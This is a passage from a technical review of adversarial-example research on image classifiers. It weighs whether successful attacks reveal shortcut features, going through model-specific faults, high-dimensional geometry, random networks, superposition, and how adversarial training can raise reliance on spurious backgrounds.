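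Buckner connects the question to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald observed so far is green, but it is also "grue", meaning green before some future date or blue after it. The evidence fits both descriptions, so it cannot by itself explain why people expect the next emerald to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people's sense of similarity around properties that were useful to their ancestors. Buckner points out that this gives people a practical reason to trust the patterns they notice, but no reason to think that other patterns fail to extend to new cases. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of color receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that people cannot, and these may matter in courtship. Buckner speculates that networks also predict protein structures from patterns that people cannot understand, spread over the whole molecule.

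To separate real patterns from artifacts, Buckner proposes a theory of artifacts built on three kinds of evidence:

- **Origins.** Researchers could classify brittle features and trace each type to the design choice that produces it. They have done this for the checkerboard patterns in some generated images, which arise partly from the step size of one operation in the network. Goh's work offers a start on the classification. Buckner sees a possible scientific use for sums of many weak features, but little for mixtures of a useful robust feature and a useless brittle one.
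- **Triangulation.** A feature that appears under many different learning methods is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them. The difficulty is knowing which aspects of the methods to vary.
- **Intervention.** Changing a real feature should change other things too. Buckner used to get migraine auras when cycling through a certain forest in bright sun, so the auras predicted the forest perfectly. But treating the migraine would not have changed the forest.

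Even a complete theory of this kind would leave part of the decision to the designers, because Buckner accepts that the same feature can be an artifact for one purpose and not for another. Lens flares, for example, are not artifacts when a film director adds them deliberately.

Some theoretical work supports the idea that brittleness can come from the learning process. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes a setting in which gradient descent, the standard training procedure, provably learns non-robust features even though more robust ones are available in the data.

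Brittle features may also have no predictive value. In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the random-target experiment with three classifiers that distinguish drones from other objects. New networks trained on the perturbed images classified further perturbed images almost perfectly for two of the classifiers, but no better than chance for the third. However, these attacks could change every pixel by a quarter or half of its full range, far more than in the usual tests. When the limit was 4/255 of the range, the new networks beat chance for all three classifiers, so the experiment is weak evidence about small perturbations.

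### Features that only one training method can use

Li and colleagues did something close to Buckner's triangulation. They start from backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a meaningless pattern in the training images and the network learns to associate it with a label. The pattern then helps the network classify images but carries no information about the object. They propose that a truly useful feature should help under several training methods, as the features people use presumably would.

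Li and colleagues compared supervised learning, which uses labels, with three self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabeled images. Contrastive learning trains a network to match altered versions of the same image, masked image modeling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. The researchers made one set of images containing the features of a robust supervised network and another containing those of an ordinary one. They trained a network on each set with each method, added a simple linear classifier, and measured accuracy on ordinary test images. They then divided this accuracy by what the same method achieved when trained on ordinary images to get a relative score.

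On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet, the lowest scores were 0.672 and 0.134. For supervised learning alone, Li and colleagues cite nearly equal CIFAR-10 figures from the original work, 0.854 and 0.823. They conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning shortcuts tied to one training method.

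The way the images were made offers another explanation. The changes that produced the robust images had no size limit, so these images came to look like the class on their label. Each non-robust image was a randomly chosen training picture altered by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, so its visible content had nothing to do with its label. A supervised network can learn from the labels that the faint pattern matters. A self-supervised network trains without labels, and almost everything it has to match, fill in or restore belongs to the visible picture, so its training does little to make it represent the pattern. It would probably score poorly on the non-robust images even if the pattern were a completely reliable property of the class.

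Li and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, starting from the brittle features of self-supervised networks. The table gives the resulting accuracies on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, where chance is 10%.

| Source of the brittle features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked-image network | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
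| Diffusion network | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

Each set of features worked best with the method it came from, although the margin for the masked-image features was negligible. Supervised and contrastive learning each got little out of the other's features. If poor results under other methods made a feature a shortcut, all four methods would be learning shortcuts, and the label would have no special role. A simpler explanation is that brittle features are specific to a training method.

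Other results suggest that self-supervised networks have their own brittle features. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that even MoCoV3, the method with consistently smaller losses, lost 54% of its ImageNet performance under attacks tailored to each image.

The separation between methods isn't complete either. When Li and colleagues attacked the usual contrastive objective, classification accuracy fell only from 78.51% to 70.31%. When they pushed the network's internal representation of the image away from its original value, accuracy fell to 33.20%, though a direct attack on the classification lowered it to 0.78%. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) reports highly effective transfer attacks built from the features of two kinds of self-supervised network.

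By Buckner's standard, dependence on the training method makes it somewhat more likely that a feature is an artifact. But this dependence doesn't show whether the feature would stop predicting the label at another hospital or with another camera, because Li and colleagues kept the source of the images the same when they varied the training method.

### Causes, content and style

In *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020) divide the causes of an image into the label, factors that can be manipulated (such as the position of a handwritten digit), and factors that can't be manipulated in the given application (such as the writer's style). A valid perturbation changes only the manipulable factors. On this causal account, an adversarial attack is a special case of such a perturbation, and a network that it fools has failed to separate the label's effect on the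 image from the effects of other causes. Training on one kind of manipulation may not fix this. When they trained a network on digits shifted in one direction, it became worse at recognizing digits shifted in the other.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, reach a stronger conclusion with a different division. In their model, content and style are independent and jointly produce the image, and only content determines the label. Once the image is known, however, style and content become correlated. If a photograph shows an orange ball, for example, learning that the lighting was orange makes it less likely that the ball itself is. A network can therefore use style to predict the label. With $X$ for the image, $Y$ for the label and $s$ for a style,

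$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid X)\,P(Y\mid X,s)$$

A small perturbation can hardly change the style, so the attack has to exploit the association between style and label for a given image. They conclude that vulnerability comes from relying too heavily on spurious correlations and is "a model phenomenon rather than merely a human phenomenon".

This seems to contradict Ilyas and colleagues, but the argument's assumptions depend on human judgment. The causal diagram is based on background knowledge, not on an analysis of the images. The argument also assumes that if an attack's changes to an image don't affect people's decisions, they must be changes in style, so predictive patterns that people can't see count as spurious by assumption. The defense derived from the diagram improves robustness, but it closely resembles existing forms of adversarial training, so its success is a weak test of the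 causal explanation.

### A criterion that does not depend on the attack

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* collects three definitions of a shortcut from earlier work. The first is a feature that fails when the data distribution changes, the second is a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and the third is a feature that is adversarially brittle. The paper attributes the third definition to Ilyas and colleagues, although they treat brittle features as legitimate signals for a classifier.

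If shortcuts are defined as brittle features, then any feature an attack shows to be brittle is a shortcut by definition, and calling it one adds no information to the attack result. Someone deciding whether to use an X-ray classifier at a new hospital wants to know whether it will fail there, and relabeling its brittle features as shortcuts does not answer that question.

The game-theory paper proposes its own definition, which compares two features. It looks at pairs of examples that differ in one feature and agree in the other, and checks whether the model wrongly separates or groups them. Suppose the task is to sort digits into low and high, and each digit is red or green. A model that sorts only by color separates a red 2 from a green 3, though both are low, and groups a red 2 with a red 8, though the 8 is high. Its shortcut bias for color relative to digit is 1, the maximum. A model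 that always sorts the digits correctly has a bias of 0.

This definition does not depend on perturbations. But the paper also proves that if some feature determines the label perfectly, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has some shortcut relative to that feature. Practically every real classifier would therefore have a shortcut before anyone attacks it, so a successful attack does not help decide whether a model has one. The size of the bias for a particular pair of features is still informative, but someone has to specify the pair first.

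Failure under changed conditions is a more useful criterion, but Geirhos and colleagues count adversarial attacks as tests of this kind. They ask that a good test involve a clear change, have a well-defined correct answer and be hard for current models, and a typical attack meets all three requirements. If an attack can serve as the changed condition, every successful attack again counts as proof of a shortcut. To avoid this, researchers have to choose the changes without using the model, for example by taking images from another hospital, camera or season.

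A brittle feature could pass such a test. Two bird species might look the same to people but reflect slightly different amounts of ultraviolet light. A calibrated camera's reading of this light could identify the species reliably, like the narrow measurement in the earlier two-class example, yet a small change to the reading would make a typical bird of one species look like the other. If the difference comes from a pigment in the feathers, it should hold in another forest and against another background. A designer who wants to identify species would have no reason to object to this feature, though the classifier would still need protection against tampering. Some real brittle features have passed a mild test of this kind, since the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on fixed-target perturbations were about as accurate on the separately collected CIFAR-10.1 images.

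In some ImageNet photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 appears to rely on fine detail that does not survive blurring. *Natural Jammers* examined the 10.0% of test photographs that this network classified correctly and a robust ResNet-50 did not. Filtering out fine detail, which blurs a picture much as a poor camera might, cut the ordinary network's accuracy on them from 100% to 23.7%. With a milder filter, it still correctly classified 85.1% of the photographs that both networks had originally got right. Part of the drop probably comes from choosing photographs by the networks' answers, because many of those chosen were borderline cases. Trimming 2% from the edges moved about a quarter of them out of the group. A cleaner test would apply the same filter to photographs chosen without looking at either network's answers.

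## Attackable models that have learned no shortcut

Brittle features are at least candidates for shortcuts, because a network learns them from its data. But an attack can also succeed on a network that has learned no unintended feature, by exploiting an accident of training, the geometry of high-dimensional inputs, or the way the network stores information. Treating such an attack as a sign of a shortcut is a false alarm. In the earlier formula, $b$ is the rate of these false alarms among models without a shortcut.

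### Faults of one network

A model-specific fault is an adversarial weakness that is peculiar to one trained network and has no connection to any predictive pattern in the data. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack to find such faults. An ordinary targeted attack changes the image to lower the network's loss on the target class, and this can add real patterns of that class. Turning a dog into an airplane, for example, may make the picture bluer, because airplanes usually appear against a blue background. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten other networks for the same task and included them in the loss that the attack minimizes:

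$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

Here $f$ is the network under attack, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$ are the other networks, and $y$ is the correct class. The first term rewards a perturbation for fooling $f$, and the second rewards it for leaving the other networks' predictions correct. A perturbation can't do both by exploiting a pattern that all the networks use in the same way, so the search has to find something specific to $f$.

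Nakkiran trained all of these networks on CIFAR-10 using the ResNet18 architecture. He then tried the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet18 and repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which a new network learns from perturbed images labeled as the next class. The table gives the results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| | Ordinary attack | Modified attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
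| Transfer to a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Test accuracy after training on the perturbed images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Test images that received the shifted label after this training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, the modified loss cut transfer from 82.5% to 1.7%. A network trained on images with the modified perturbations mostly gave test images the shifted label, so it had learned from the visible content. This result shows that the perturbations contain little usable information about the target class, although they make $f$ choose that class almost every time. They may still contain a predictive pattern, because the second term of the loss rewards adding faint patterns of the original class. In images labeled as the next class, these patterns would also teach the network the shifted answer.

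The modified attack succeeded nearly as often as the ordinary one within the same budget, so a network without any of the shared brittle patterns would probably still fail a test at 8/255. But the attack needed an extra term to isolate these faults, and more than half of the ordinary perturbations transferred. Ordinary attacks on ordinary networks therefore seem to rely heavily on shared patterns.

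Nakkiran also constructed a task whose data contain no brittle pattern. The images are the size of CIFAR-10 images and are entirely black (−1) or entirely white (1), apart from random noise of at most 0.1 in each pixel. Ten percent of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fit 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel, or half a percent of the distance from black to white, was then enough to flip its classification of almost every test image.

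The network can fit a wrong label only by treating one white image differently from the white images around it. The pixel noise makes this possible, since without it all white images would be identical. The network's output then has to change steeply over very short distances, which an attacker can exploit. After one pass through the training data, the network had learned the intended rule but had not yet fitted the wrong labels, and it was still robust. It became vulnerable by memorizing exceptions to the rule.

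Ilyas and colleagues called this a neat demonstration that overfitting can cause adversarial examples, but they stood by their main claim that such examples will not disappear once developers fix the faults in their models. A tester who wants to infer a shortcut from an attack needs the stronger claim that nearly all adversarial examples come from useful features.

### Rare errors in many dimensions

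Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task with a known correct rule. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the network has to identify which sphere the point is on. Only the distance from the center determines the label. The points cover each sphere evenly, so no direction is associated with either class and there is no spurious feature to learn.

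A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack then used projected gradient descent but moved the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so that each altered point was a legitimate example of the same class. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

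Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors have to be close by if there are any appreciable number of them. If a model classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles it, to about 0.21. The reason is that most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, wherever one places the poles. A model can keep its errors as far as possible from other points by gathering them in a cap around one pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the surface already extends almost to the equator, where most points are.

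The theorem makes no assumption about the model. It assumes an even distribution over the sphere and a nonzero error rate, and vulnerability is not inevitable without errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

The $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network makes no errors if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. With unlimited training points, every coefficient ended up in this range, and the network had no adversarial examples. With one million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients fell outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$, because the effects of coefficients that were too high and too low nearly always cancelled out. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a robust classifier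 for the two spheres, using a graph of which points lie close together.

It is debatable whether the imperfect ellipsoid is a shortcut. It is an inaccurate version of the intended rule and uses no accompanying feature, but it would fail on points concentrated along its worst directions. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that in 2,000 dimensions, a model could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an error rate of about $10^{-14}$. Such a model would be much closer to a shortcut as Geirhos and colleagues define it.

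For real images, this geometry explains only part of the vulnerability. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for the MNIST digits that covered 1% of the data and was on average 6.59 away from the images. A real convolutional network made errors on 0.7% of the test images, but the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The geometry of the data would therefore allow a network with this error rate to be about five times as robust.

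### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it cannot have learned a shortcut, but mathematicians have proved that many such networks are easy to attack. The basic argument applies to a linear function $f(x) = w\cdot x$ that classifies an input by the sign of $f(x)$. If $w$ points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to any given input, so $|f(x)|$ is typically only about $\|w\|\,\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. Moving the input along $w$ by about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is enough to change the sign. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so this distance is about 1/55 of $\|x\|$.

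The proofs extend this argument by showing that a random network is nearly linear around a typical input. The output is moderate in size, the gradient is not too small, and the gradient hardly changes within the distance needed to cross the boundary. The results differ mainly in the networks they cover:

- Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, treat networks of fixed depth in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. Their units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive ones unchanged. The result holds for most inputs from any distribution, including tasks for which a robust classifier exists.
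- Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, need only one gradient step. They cover two-layer ReLU networks that are somewhat wider than the input, and networks with smooth units that can also be narrower. In both cases, the width has to grow more slowly than exponentially with the input dimension.
- Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, allow many layers, as long as the depth is fixed and no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. They also prove that sufficiently deep random networks compute an almost constant function, which leaves nothing to attack.
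- Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extend the one-step result to convolutional networks, the type long standard for images. They assume smooth units, a fixed depth and a limit on how the layer widths change.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that geometric arguments like the one about spheres explain why adversarial examples are common, but not why simple gradient methods find them. In random networks, near-linearity explains both, because the gradient at the starting point stays approximately correct all the way to the decision boundary.

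It is less clear how much of this carries over to trained networks. Training on real labels can push inputs further from the boundary than a random network places them, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to "lazy" training, a theoretical regime in which the weights stay close to their random starting values. Networks in this regime can provably generalize well and still be fooled by a single gradient step on the input. Daniely and Schacham also trained small networks to distinguish odd from even MNIST digits, after scaling every image to a length of 28. For most images, they found an adversarial perturbation only a few units long. This fits the theory, but brittle features in the digits could also be the cause.

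### A visual task with a known rule

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested networks on a task where they controlled how every image was generated. Each image shows a curve, and the network has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A list of hidden parameters determines the curve, so a program can draw it, compute the correct label and recompute the label after any change to the parameters. They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million images of 60 by 60 pixels without repeating any.

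The network correctly classified 98.75% of new images and 98.72% of curves from a different formula, so it passed a mild test of changed conditions. It might still rely on a cue that usually accompanies a crossing, such as a large loop, but that cue would have to work for nearly 99% of the curves in both families.

A pixel attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, which makes changes that are very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.86%. When Kindermans and Staats attacked the hidden parameters, so that every altered image still showed a properly drawn curve, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. The remaining errors tended to involve curves that almost or only just crossed themselves. Pixel attacks succeeded on both easy and difficult curves.

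Their explanation is that the drawing program that made the training images never produces the kind of faint disturbance the pixel attack adds, so the training data does not determine how the network should respond to attacked images. To test this, they added random noise to the training images. The attacked images then fell within the range of the training data, and accuracy under the same attack rose to 92.84%. The task did not change, and the network did not need a different rule for recognizing a crossing.

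Doubling the resolution in each direction made the defense somewhat weaker. With the attack budget doubled to keep the change per pixel the same, the noise-trained network kept 88.52% accuracy. Kindermans and Staats note that training with noise helps much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They suggest this is partly because such datasets are too small and have ambiguous labels, as when a photograph prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries. The difference could also arise because these datasets contain brittle predictive features, which the curve images probably lack.

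### Overlapping features

Superposition is a network's storage of more features than it has dimensions. Many researchers think of a network's internal state as a sum of directions, one for each feature present in the input. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more by letting the directions overlap slightly. Each active feature then also registers faintly as other features. With $a_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ for its direction (scaled to length 1), the reading for feature $j$ is

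$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum is called interference. It usually stays small because few features are active at once and their effects partly cancel out, but an attacker can make the effects add up. Suppose that 1,000 input features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.01. Each change adds 0.001 to the reading of the target, so together they add 1.0, as much as if the target feature were fully present. If the signs of the changes were random, the total would typically be about 0.03. If each feature is a separate input, the perturbation has an ℓ2 size of about 0.32, while raising the target directly by 1.0 would take a change of size 1.0.

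Many small shifts add up here, as they do with the weak clues in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. But those weak clues all predict the label, while the overlapping features may have nothing to do with the class and affect the answer only because the network stores them in nearly the same place.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea with a small network that Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. The rarer the features are, the more of them it stores. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these networks with different levels of feature rarity and attacked them with perturbations of 10% of the average input size. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension but dipped where the network arranged features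 in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number.

They also tested the reverse direction and found that, for features of the same rarity, adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks. In the example they examined, the overlap between features was on average twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

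Nobody can directly control superposition in a large image network, so the evidence is indirect. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to express a network's internal state as a combination of a few features from a long list. For ResNet18s trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed the states of robust networks more accurately, which suggests that features overlap less in these networks. Images attacked by projected gradient descent also activated more features than clean images did. In the last stage of the ordinary pipeline, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351, a factor of 2.8, compared with factors of 1.1 to 1.4 in earlier stages. An attack that adds brittle patterns of the target class might also activate extra features, so this count can't distinguish the two explanations.

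### Vulnerability without any misleading cue

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence that superposition can cause a false alarm. In its artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. None of the numbers is misleading, and the correct answer can be recomputed after every perturbation. The network must pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. It reaches over 95% accuracy but can still be attacked.

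For a linear network of this kind, they derived the best perturbation for changing the answer from class $j$ to class $k$:

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

Here $W_e$ holds the weights that compress the input, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The perturbations that projected gradient descent found closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget, because every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

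Attacks on overlapping features can transfer between separately trained networks. When the inputs were unrelated to one another, the networks arranged the classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. Successful transfer therefore does not prove that a perturbation contains a pattern that predicts the label.

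Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the output. For each attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed the network towards each class and compared this with a prediction based on the overlaps between classes in the final layer. They left out the original and target classes, which would have matched automatically. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the measured and predicted values was 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 with ten. Clean accuracy was 58.7% with two dimensions and 89.3% with ten, so the correlation was strongest in a network that had lost much of its accuracy.

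Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, can produce the same effect without a narrow layer by making a network use fewer dimensions than it has. In a transformer without the narrow layer, increasing weight decay reduced the number of dimensions it effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. These correlations describe the form of the attacks and don't measure what share of them superposition causes. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and they expect it to matter most in networks with little spare capacity.

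### Objections to the superposition account

The original 2022 experiments found a correlation between superposition and vulnerability, which a third factor could explain. A network that has to learn more features also gives an attacker more features to exploit, whether or not they overlap. This explanation fails in the artificial task used by Stevinson and colleagues. When the classes no longer overlapped, the attacker could still manipulate the evidence for every class but could not fool the network. The researchers also forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

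The objection has more force for networks that become robust through adversarial training. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave the same kind of small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stand in for non-robust features. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity. An ordinary network kept all 100 features at two of these levels. Lower superposition may therefore be a side effect of dropping brittle features. But the design made the network likely to drop the weak features, since they never exceed 0.2 while the attacker's budget is roughly 1. The network also reconstructs its inputs instead of classifying them, so its weak features have small values but don't predict a label.

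Another objection is that the measure of features per dimension depends on the size of the weights. In many networks, multiplying the weights by a constant increases this measure without changing any answer. The scale does matter in the small reconstruction network, because it uses the same weights to compress and to reconstruct. But the measure doesn't carry over to ordinary classifiers, which is one reason Gorton and Lewis used autoencoders for ResNet18.

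Network shape is a harder problem for the superposition account. If narrow layers have to pack features more tightly, deep and narrow networks should be less robust than shallow and wide ones with the same accuracy and number of weights, but experiments have found the opposite. Defenders reply that a deep, narrow network with the same features and the same total number of units need not have more superposition. The counterargument is that each layer still has to carry the same information about the image in fewer units. The dispute depends partly on whether superposition is a property of a layer or of a whole network. Depth may also affect robustness in other ways. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues gives an extreme example, in which very deep random networks hardly respond to their input.

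### How much each cause adds to false alarms

The curve task gives the most direct estimate of $b$ for a trained network. The pixel attack defeated about 87% of the images the network had classified correctly. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a shortcut, and a tester attacks one image it classifies correctly. Even if attacks always succeeded on models with a shortcut, a success would raise that probability only to $1/(1+0.87)$, or about 53%. The estimate comes from a single network and an artificial task, but it shows that missing training data around the clean images can by itself make the test nearly useless.

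Model-specific faults could have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, where Nakkiran's attack succeeded 98.6% of the time without relying on patterns of the target class. His experiments don't show how often the attack would succeed at much smaller budgets. Memorized label errors are a proven cause only in his black-and-white images, where one label in ten was wrong.

The geometry of the data probably causes fewer false alarms at small budgets, because the MNIST comparison allows for much more robust networks with the same error rate. The theorems about random networks show that vulnerability is common before training, but they give no rate for fully trained classifiers. For superposition, $b$ can range from zero to a large value in an artificial task, depending on the width of one layer, but superposition's contribution in a standard image classifier is unknown. Some overlap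 is hard to avoid in a network like ResNet18, which computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions.

These contributions do not simply add up, because an attack needs only one weakness within its budget. Removing one cause prevents false alarms only on inputs where no other cause lets the attack succeed. In the curve task, training with noise alone reduced misclassification under the same attack to at most about 7% of images. A successful attack on a network trained this way would be much better evidence of a shortcut if networks with shortcuts remained vulnerable after the same training, which Kindermans and Staats did not test.

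## Shortcuts that small perturbations do not expose

A network can rely on a shortcut and still resist every attack within the perturbation budget. Suppose it recognizes cows by the grass around them. To fool it, an attacker has to make a large part of the picture look less like grass, and a change of 4/255 per pixel may not be enough. The toy model of Tsipras and colleagues allows for this, because its strong feature survives the attack but could represent the grass as easily as the cow.

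In the earlier formula, $a$ is the rate of successful attacks among models with a shortcut. Shortcuts that small perturbations do not expose lower $a$, so a failed attack is weaker evidence that a model has no shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* lists three definitions of a shortcut, and the one that requires an adversarially brittle feature excludes shortcuts of this kind.

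### How adversarial training can reward a spurious feature

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can even increase a model's reliance on spurious features. They start with linear regression, where a model predicts a number $Y$ as a weighted sum of features $X$, with weights $\theta$. Only the core features influence $Y$, while the spurious features correlate with the core ones. All features and the noise in $Y$ follow normal distributions.

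An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can shift the prediction by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ and will always shift it away from the correct value. The size of the error on every example therefore grows by that amount. Averaging the squared errors gives the adversarial loss:

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the mean squared error without an attack, $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2\approx 0.36$. The attacker's budget limits the ℓp norm of the perturbation, and $q$ satisfies $1/p+1/q=1$. The damage from an ℓ2 attack depends on the ℓ2 norm of the weights, and the damage from an ℓ∞ attack depends on the sum of their absolute values. For an ℓ1 attack, where the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, the damage depends on the largest absolute weight.

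In this example, one core and one spurious feature always have the same value in the training data. The weights (1, 0) use only the core feature, and the weights (0.5, 0.5) use both equally. Both sets of weights make the same predictions on this data, so ordinary training gives no basis for choosing between them. The table shows how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can shift each prediction. In the last row, the spurious feature is always three times as large as the core one, so a weight of 1/3 on it gives the same predictions.

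| Weights (core, spurious) | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5), equal scale | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (0, 1/3), spurious feature three times as large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Using both features cuts the effect of an ℓ2 attack by 29%, because the attacker has to divide the budget between them. With $\sigma_\theta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the adversarial loss falls from 0.34 to 0.19, while the ordinary loss stays at 0.01. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full budget, so spreading the weight across both features does not help. The spurious feature helps against this attacker only if it has the larger scale, because a given change then has less effect.

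Relying on the spurious feature causes errors when conditions change. If that feature takes the opposite sign at a new hospital, the weights (1, 0) work as before, (0.5, 0.5) predict zero for every patient, and (0, 1/3) give every prediction the wrong sign.

Real spurious features usually agree with the core features, but not always. Using them therefore raises $\sigma_\theta$ but reduces the effect of the attack, and adversarial training balances the two. Moayeri and colleagues computed the best weights for an example with two core and three spurious features. As the ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget grew, more of the weight moved to the spurious features. With an ℓ∞ budget, this happened only after they scaled those features up. When they broke the correlations, performance consistently dropped more for models that could use all the features than for models restricted to the core ones.

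The theorem treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input. This assumption suits backgrounds better than object color. The theorem also describes the goal of adversarial training with unlimited data, not what training achieves on a finite dataset.

### Backgrounds and robust networks

Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten ResNet18s and ten ResNet50s. For each architecture, they used five networks trained with ℓ2 budgets (0.25 to 5) and five trained with ℓ∞ budgets (0.5/255 to 8/255). They compared these with ordinary networks of the same architecture.

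ImageNet-9 groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones and includes test images with swapped backgrounds. The new background comes from another image of the same class in one set and from an image of a random class in another. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two sets. Nine of the ten networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 perturbations had a larger gap than the ordinary network, but only five of the ten trained with ℓ∞ perturbations did. The ResNet50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50.

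Waterbirds is an artificial dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer for each network on these images. All ten networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations, and six of the ten trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary networks did. On both datasets, the loss grew almost steadily with the size of the perturbations used in training.

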